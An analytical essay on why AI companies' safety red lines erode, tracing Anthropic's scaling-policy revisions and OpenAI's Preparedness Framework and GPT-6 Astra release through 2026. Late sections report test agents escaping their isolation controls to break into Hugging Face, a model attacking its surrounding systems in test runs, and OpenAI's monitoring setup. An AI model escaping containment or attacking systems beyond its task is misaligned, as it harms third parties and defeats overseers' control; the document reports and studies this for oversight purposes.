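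Then a model crosses the threshold. The company has already gained the 8, and it must now choose between losing 20 by halting and losing, say, 12 in trust by going ahead. It goes ahead because that loses less, even though its values haven't changed and it has learned nothing new about the danger. If outsiders see this coming, they won't believe the promise and the company will miss out on the 3 it could have gained, so it can benefit from a rule it is unable to break.

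Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) discusses a related problem. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Ulysses expects his judgement to fail, whereas the company in the example reasons equally well on both occasions. A real company could have both problems, especially if people are excited about a new model and a competitor is about to release its own. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about applying the story to politics, where people who claim to be binding themselves are often binding somebody else. Founders who write a safety policy may likewise be trying to bind later executives, who never agreed to it and may feel free to change it.

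The crew can do their job because the wax in their ears keeps them from hearing the song. Similarly, an outside body can help a company keep its promise if that body gains nothing from the release. In the example, a body that could impose a penalty of more than 20 for breaking the promise would leave the company better off, because outsiders could then believe the promise. Governments are tempted to let inflation rise for a short-term boost to employment, so many have given control of interest rates to an independent central bank.

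Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Adam Posen argued that both may result from powerful groups that dislike inflation, in which case independence itself would explain less of the difference in inflation. Bennett McCallum objected that a government that can take back control of monetary policy has only relocated the commitment problem. An AI company that can dismiss its outside reviewers, or withhold test results from them, has the same weakness.

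Since some thresholds will need correcting, the outside body should be able to approve changes as well as enforce the rule. Above all, the people who judge new evidence should not be the ones who would profit from accepting it.

### How a deviation becomes normal

Time inconsistency applies when people can tell they are breaking the rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

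The design assumed that gas would not damage the rings. Engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first found such damage after a flight in 1981. They ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and recommended flying again. When damage on later flights fell within that margin, the calculation seemed correct. In 1985 they found worse damage, including a case in which gas got past the main ring and eroded the backup. They reviewed the evidence again and accepted slightly more damage.

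Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Each time a sign of danger appeared, engineers and managers formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and flew the shuttle. Each successful flight then became part of the evidence for the next review. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Even the waivers that let the shuttle fly with a known problem were an approved procedure.

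NASA had test data at every step, which makes it hard to distinguish eroding a safety standard from correcting it. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, argued that the O-rings were never meant to erode, so any erosion meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint. The fact that a ring had eroded only a third as deep as it would take to make it fail was therefore no proof of a safety margin. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a harmless release as evidence about a danger it has not explained.

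Critics of Vaughan's account think it is too kind to the managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that it attributes the launch decision to culture when managers who wanted to launch had used their power over engineers who didn't. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. Six months before the accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the problem could cost lives. Vaughan replies that Thiokol's engineers had recommended accepting the risk before earlier flights, so the dispute on the night before the launch came after years of agreement.

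Vaughan also chose a case that ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle, and a study of one accident can't show how often accepting anomalies is dangerous. When the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found a similar history of accepting damage from falling foam, but they too were looking back from an accident. *Challenger* is good evidence that an organisation can gradually accept more risk while following its own procedures, but weaker evidence that nobody involved knew better.

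### What the theories predict about AI thresholds

The theories disagree about who will put pressure on a threshold and what would keep it in place.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Audience costs | Companies keep prominent promises more often than obscure ones, and lose staff, customers or political support when they break them | A company drops a prominent promise and loses very little |
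| Snyder and Borghard's doubts | Only people who already wanted the halt object, and companies leave themselves loopholes | Customers who wanted the model leave because the company broke its word |
| Lasting reputation | After one retreat, outsiders trust the next promise less and challengers push harder | Outsiders judge the next promise only by what the company stands to gain or lose |
| Time inconsistency | Limits hold while they are remote and loosen when a halt becomes expensive, unless an outsider can enforce them | A company accepts an expensive halt without outside pressure, or enforceable limits give way just as easily |
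| Normalization of deviance | Staff accept slightly worse results at each review, citing earlier releases that did no harm, and believe they are following the policy | Records show that decision-makers knew they were breaking the policy |

Time inconsistency and normalization both predict that a limit will weaken as models approach it, so the timing of a change doesn't show which one is responsible. The reasons people gave one another at the time are better evidence. Executives abandoning an expensive promise will talk about competitors and lost revenue, while staff who have come to accept a deviation will talk about how well the last few models turned out. A company's public explanation is less reliable, since an executive worried about revenue has a strong incentive to talk about the company's safety record.

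## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, ends with a changelog that covers all of them. Outsiders can use the changelog and the older texts to trace the company's red lines over three years and see which parts were weakened.

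### The promise of 2023

The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was a stricter set, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them as it learned more.

Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

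Version 1.0 also set some firm numerical requirements. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and leave a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods.

There was a narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (2026) for the research organisation GovAI, traces it through the policy's versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help to stop it.

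### Version 2.0: looser tests and a wider exception

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Alongside it, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first version and admitted to four lapses. It had finished its most recent tests three days late. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. And it had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

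Anthropic dealt with the last lapse by tracking such gaps more carefully. In the other three cases it changed the rule. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, dropped the requirement to use tests specified in advance, and replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect a model's results.

This looks a lot like the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, but Anthropic's reasons were about the tests. Testing every three months had pushed staff to favor frequent tests over good ones, and nobody could be confident that six was the right buffer. The longer interval is therefore a plausible correction. Removing the numerical buffer is harder to defend, because doubt about the right number does not justify having none, and an informal estimate gives outsiders much less to check.

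Anthropic also downgraded a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Crossing it had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that prompted only more testing and faster preparation. The company now believed that the abilities it had first described did not call for ASL-3, though the changelog gives no data for this. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the policy's aim also narrowed from "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, to security against thieves.

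Other parts became stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. It also reversed the burden of proof in testing, so the company had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The most important loosening in version 2.0 may have been to the exception, which had previously been for emergencies. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. To do so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but not this one.

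### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: two changes just before ASL-3

Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company built models at the level below. Anthropic now promised only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

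That reason is sensible as far as it goes, but the old promise made the company choose its next test before it knew which result it would want, and the new one doesn't. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had cited the old promise when a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. He pointed out that Anthropic would have to set the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic withdrew the promise about seven weeks before it reached that level.

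Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

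Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a public model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument was about the danger rather than competitors, and Anthropic announced the change. But it cited no new evidence, did not replace the old requirement, and eased the standard a week before it had to meet it. The change is therefore closer to erosion than to correction, though it is a small one.

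The activation itself is good evidence that a red line can hold. Anthropic could not show that its new model was safely below the biological threshold, so it treated the threshold as crossed, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers, and that it did so at reasonable cost. The threshold held despite the uncertainty about the model, at a level where the company could afford to comply.

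### Version 3.0 replaces the promise to pause

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The executive summary of version 2.2 had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such commitment. Instead, it has a table listing dangerous abilities, what Anthropic plans to do about each, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

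Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from its own plans. For AI that dramatically speeds up research, it recommends that every developer be able to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, test its models for misalignment and publish the results. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

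Two new kinds of document took over some of the earlier policy's functions. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, though they "are not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risk from competitors, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company.

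What remains of the promise to delay is in Appendix A, which covers three situations:

- Anthropic is in the lead. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
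- Competitors are careful. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their level of risk reduction, and delay until it does.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but now it begins with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind. The reversal matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common. Anthropic needed grounds to relax its safeguards under the old clause, whereas it can now proceed unless it has grounds to delay.

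Over three versions of the policy, the exception applied first only in an extreme emergency, then when a rival was careless, and finally under normal conditions. This part of the policy most resembles salami tactics, although there were only two changes and Anthropic made the second openly. The capability thresholds had moved much less.

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under Version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before removing the threshold, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. However, Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by that model without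 waiting for a model to cross the threshold. The new Risk Reports continue that practice, so Anthropic still produces much of the documentation that the threshold was supposed to require.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite, the first of which it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue convincingly that they are safe, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but they are unlikely to act when it is unclear whether a model has crossed one.

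The second reason is a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened. It also says that governments have moved slowly and now put competitiveness first.

Third, some of the safeguards may be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

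Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. The old policy already required the company to treat ambiguous results as crossing a threshold, and it did so in May 2025. Higher levels differ in what crossing a threshold would require. The judgement that the strongest security was impossible wasn't new either. RAND published it in May 2024, before version 2.0 of the policy, and in May 2025 Anthropic still said it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

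The politics had changed since 2023, and Anthropic had learned how much work ASL-3 took. These are reasons to think that a pause would be expensive and might achieve little, but they aren't evidence that an unprotected model is less dangerous, so version 3.0 fails the test for a correction. It doesn't quite fit the usual picture of erosion either, because Anthropic gave up its main promise in one large step and explained at length what it was doing. As the theory of time inconsistency predicts, Anthropic kept the limit while doing so required little sacrifice and dropped it as an expensive halt became a real prospect.

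Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has also argued, in Williams and Freund's summary, that a threshold can distort the assessment it depends on. If declaring a threshold crossed would force a company into ruinous safeguards or a long pause, its staff have a strong reason not to declare it. They can be more honest in a report that has no automatic consequences.

### What the critics say, and the replies

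Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, argues that Anthropic broke a promise that others had relied on. Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions. Mowshowitz counters by quoting Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

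These conversations were private, but one exchange was public. When a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. His words can be read either way, and that ambiguity is much of the problem. Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, but staff cited the firmness of its lines when answering people who doubted the company.

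Critics such as Mowshowitz also see a pattern. He recalls that many people once believed Anthropic had promised not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did so, people who had relied on this belief were told that there had been no promise. If the research is right that one retreat invites further challenges, the new commitments can be expected to carry less weight.

But hardly anyone in this debate thinks that Anthropic should have kept the old rule. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and says that Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz thinks that admitting the change early was more honest than quietly breaking the rule before a release. They object that Anthropic gained staff, goodwill and political credit from the promise and should now lose some of them. Otherwise, other companies could make similar promises with just as little to lose.

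Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026 and was looking for the firm commitments that would have the most effect in that environment. He thought the new commitments still had some force, especially those that let third parties verify what Anthropic reports. Habryka objected that a commitment isn't firm if a company is still experimenting with it.

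Williams and Freund take a middle position. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny, but one that admits a high risk in a report and then justifies deployment probably won't. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in dropping the commitment but won't publish similar reports.

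They came to a more favourable view after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and then used the rival clause, which would have tempted it to describe each increase in risk as small. Or it could drop the promise and say so, which they think was the best option. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they felt that less had been lost. Even so, they think it could have made less demanding commitments, such as guaranteeing staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have left it far behind its rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

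### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic put versions 3.1 to 3.4 into effect between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Several changes clearly tightened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewer. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a published report.

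Other changes loosened the policy's requirements. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to criticise each Risk Report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only had to seek "comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from whoever wrote the report. Unredacted reports had gone to all staff with ordinary clearance. From July they only had to go to at least 200 employees, because Anthropic was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. The rest of the staff would still see a version with few redactions.

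Version 3.3 made the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. A model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team. Now it must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. But the weapon only has to threaten damage comparable to COVID-19, whereas the earlier text required damage "far beyond" it. Anthropic also fixed the baseline for comparison as a world with the best AI models of 2023. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this stops the threshold from rising as public tools improve.

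The threshold for AI research changed more often than any other, as its successive definitions show.

| Version | What crosses the line | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Meet ASL-3 security and make a written case that it has dealt with misalignment risks |
| 2.2, upper threshold | A model can dramatically speed up the scaling of AI | Meet at least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |
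| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue its own safety plans and publish Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | Much the same as in 3.0 |

Version 3.1 settled an ambiguity by specifying that the overall pace of AI improvement had to double, rather than the productivity of researchers. This standard is harder to reach, since twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this definition.

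A footnote to version 3.4 gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic also decided in version 3.4 that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, AI tools might restore it to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain would otherwise have taken two years. But the threshold would not be crossed, because progress would be no faster than before the shortage.

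Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace suggests this has not begun. This published argument addresses the danger, but it is incomplete. The safeguards attached to the threshold are partly meant to prevent theft and sabotage, and a model able to double the pace of research would be worth stealing and well placed to do harm whether or not chips were in short supply.

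### Declaring the threshold met

The revised definition soon mattered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the changes to both thresholds since the previous report. METR examined the part on automated research using unpublished company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect, was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

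Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. METR discloses in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

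At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about the risks it faced. *Anthropic: We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line* (2026), from the newsletter Ghosts in the Machine, followed successive drafts of the company's prospectus. In the 2 November draft, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, a warning absent from the 26 October draft. It also said that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy.

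On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Nicholas Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the earlier statement was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

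This episode gives Karnofsky's argument some support. In February, Anthropic had struggled to say whether it had reached a threshold with demanding consequences. In November, it declared on the basis of a forecast that it had met a higher threshold, when doing so committed it to very little. The old upper threshold would have required security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, meeting the higher threshold triggered plans and reports, and a duty to delay only if one of the situations in Appendix A applied. But investor disclosure rules may have influenced the declaration just as much as these lighter requirements, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic could have made it months earlier.

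### A delay that the policy did not require

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects would continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents the delay as a first voluntary step towards the principles behind proposed legislation. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the industry has to slow down enough to get through its most dangerous period safely.

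Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic did not present it as a response to any threshold. The announcement came 20 days after the company declared its research threshold met, and the same worries may lie behind both, but the policy did not require a delay once the threshold was met. Anthropic had been moving in this direction for some weeks. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), reported that the company's October roadmap promised a policy on the speed of research as well as on the release of dangerous models.

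Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Delaying one large training run needn't hold up the research that feeds into it, and it doesn't slow other companies. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it leaves out any security improvements Anthropic makes in the meantime, which were the delay's stated purpose. Still, it suggests that pausing training for six weeks adds less than six weeks of safety.

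The delay counts against the most cynical view of version 3.0, that a company freed from its promise would never hold back. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. It is unclear whether six weeks qualifies, but Anthropic chose to delay when no rival clause or regulator required it and a strict reading of its own policy allowed it to carry on.

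In the terms Fearon uses for states, the delay sinks costs without tying hands. It is some evidence of what Anthropic's leaders care about now, but it doesn't make another delay more likely if those leaders change their minds or a competitor pulls ahead. Outsiders could not have planned around the delay in advance, or accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had never happened.

A fixed line would have given outsiders that standard, but the old one might well not have held. If version 2.2 had still applied in November, Anthropic would probably have had to secure its models against theft by states, a level of security it describes as very hard to reach alone. It could have halted, perhaps for years, invoked the rival clause or rewritten the policy under pressure. Anthropic had set the line where the danger seemed to be, but by the time it got there, the required response was too demanding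 to be credible. A shorter automatic delay might have been easier to keep. The 14-day wait is such a rule, with a set length and a clear trigger, so an evaluator inside the company could easily spot a breach. But because Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, it can drop the rule at any time without breaking a promise.

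## OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause when it declared that its research threshold had been met. OpenAI reached its top threshold three months earlier, in August 2026, when its policy still contained the instruction to "halt further development". It paused some of the work, tightened its security, and released the model, GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing that it might have crossed the threshold. Whether OpenAI respected its red line depends on what the policy required, and OpenAI had rewritten those requirements in April 2025.

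### What the policy required in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research alone. Each area had one rating for the model without safeguards and another for the model with them. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower. It could therefore keep developing a model with critical abilities if safeguards lowered the rating to high or below. Work to make the model safer could continue at any rating.

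A forecast was enough to trigger the limit. In one of the framework's worked examples, staff find a better way to prompt models and project that the next model will reach critical cyber ability within six months. OpenAI stops training that model until safeguards would keep it at the "high" level, and outside auditors check the result if OpenAI can find qualified ones.

OpenAI (2025) repeated the limit on development in a February update for the AI summit in Paris. Two months later it replaced the ratings with only two levels, High and Critical, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

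| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Developing a High model | Security strong enough to prevent theft | Security controls that meet a listed High standard |
| Releasing a High model | Safeguards bring the rating down to medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
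| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards bring the rating down to high, with dependable evidence that the model won't start critical tasks uninstructed | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level, which must then sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Releasing a Critical model | Safeguards bring the rating down to medium | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent audits, on a schedule set by an internal advisory group or at leadership's request | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available |

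OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with self-replication, to a list of "research categories" that it would study without setting thresholds for a halt. For nuclear weapons, it cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and the difficulty of studying classified information. For self-replication, it said only that its account of the danger was not mature enough. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself with minimal instruction would have counted as critical. From April 2025, that ability alone no longer stopped development, although OpenAI had offered no evidence that it was less dangerous than previously assumed.

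The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became easier to reach. One route to Critical in 2023 was finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", a standard that perhaps no model could meet. The 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could easily have argued that Astra fell short on that route. OpenAI also began requiring safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber ability.

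The change to the release rule is harder to classify. In its changelog, OpenAI calls rerunning ability tests on a model with its safeguards in place a "flawed approach". This is a reasonable complaint, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly until someone finds a way around the refusals. Mowshowitz made a related point about the framework's first version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, arguing that no tester inside a company can draw out everything that internet users will. Testing each safeguard directly is a better method, but OpenAI also replaced a fixed level that a model had to stay below with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

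### The rival clause

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

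These conditions are in some ways tighter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which applied even when a careless rival was only about to reach a threshold. But the minimum depends on the least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 of every 100 attackers, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40. OpenAI could loosen its filters until they stopped 50, provided it judged that doing so hardly made the world more dangerous. If another company then released a model whose filters stopped 20, OpenAI could loosen its filters again.

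OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its four main posts about Astra, and it can't use the clause in secret. However, competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because the framework requires its advisory group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. That step doesn't require a public acknowledgement or a minimum level of protection.

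### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and that they got past the controls meant to isolate them. Nobody was monitoring the model responsible. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had already restricted its research systems because of the incident when Astra's test results arrived.

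On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said it might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

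Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training met the new requirements and was continuing. Many other workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

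OpenAI's detectors continuously checked a model's internal activity and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which were meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that nothing was wrong. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also said that it would "evolve" the framework to bring these safeguards together.

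OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company also judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, initially limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

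### How much of the delay came from the threshold

OpenAI treated uncertain results as a reason to act, publicly announced that the model had crossed the threshold, and accepted delay and expense. It therefore avoided one of the easiest ways to weaken a red line, which is to cross it without saying so. The restrictions also made the product less useful. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged they would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

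The safeguards appear to have improved too. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests, so they are better evidence of improvement over the earlier model than of safety when skilled attackers use Astra.

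The threshold accounts for less of the delay than the dates suggest. OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's results. In September, it said that the two-week pause followed the incident and that smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. The incident was in July, so much of that pause may have been over before OpenAI reached any conclusion about whether Astra had reached the threshold. Even without a red line, an embarrassing attack on another company would probably have led to better isolation and monitoring.

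The threshold did lead to some of the measures. After 7 August, OpenAI applied its strictest security to all Astra workloads and extended monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. It designated the model Critical, which required the company to justify its safeguards before release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model, so outsiders can't tell how long the threshold delayed the release.

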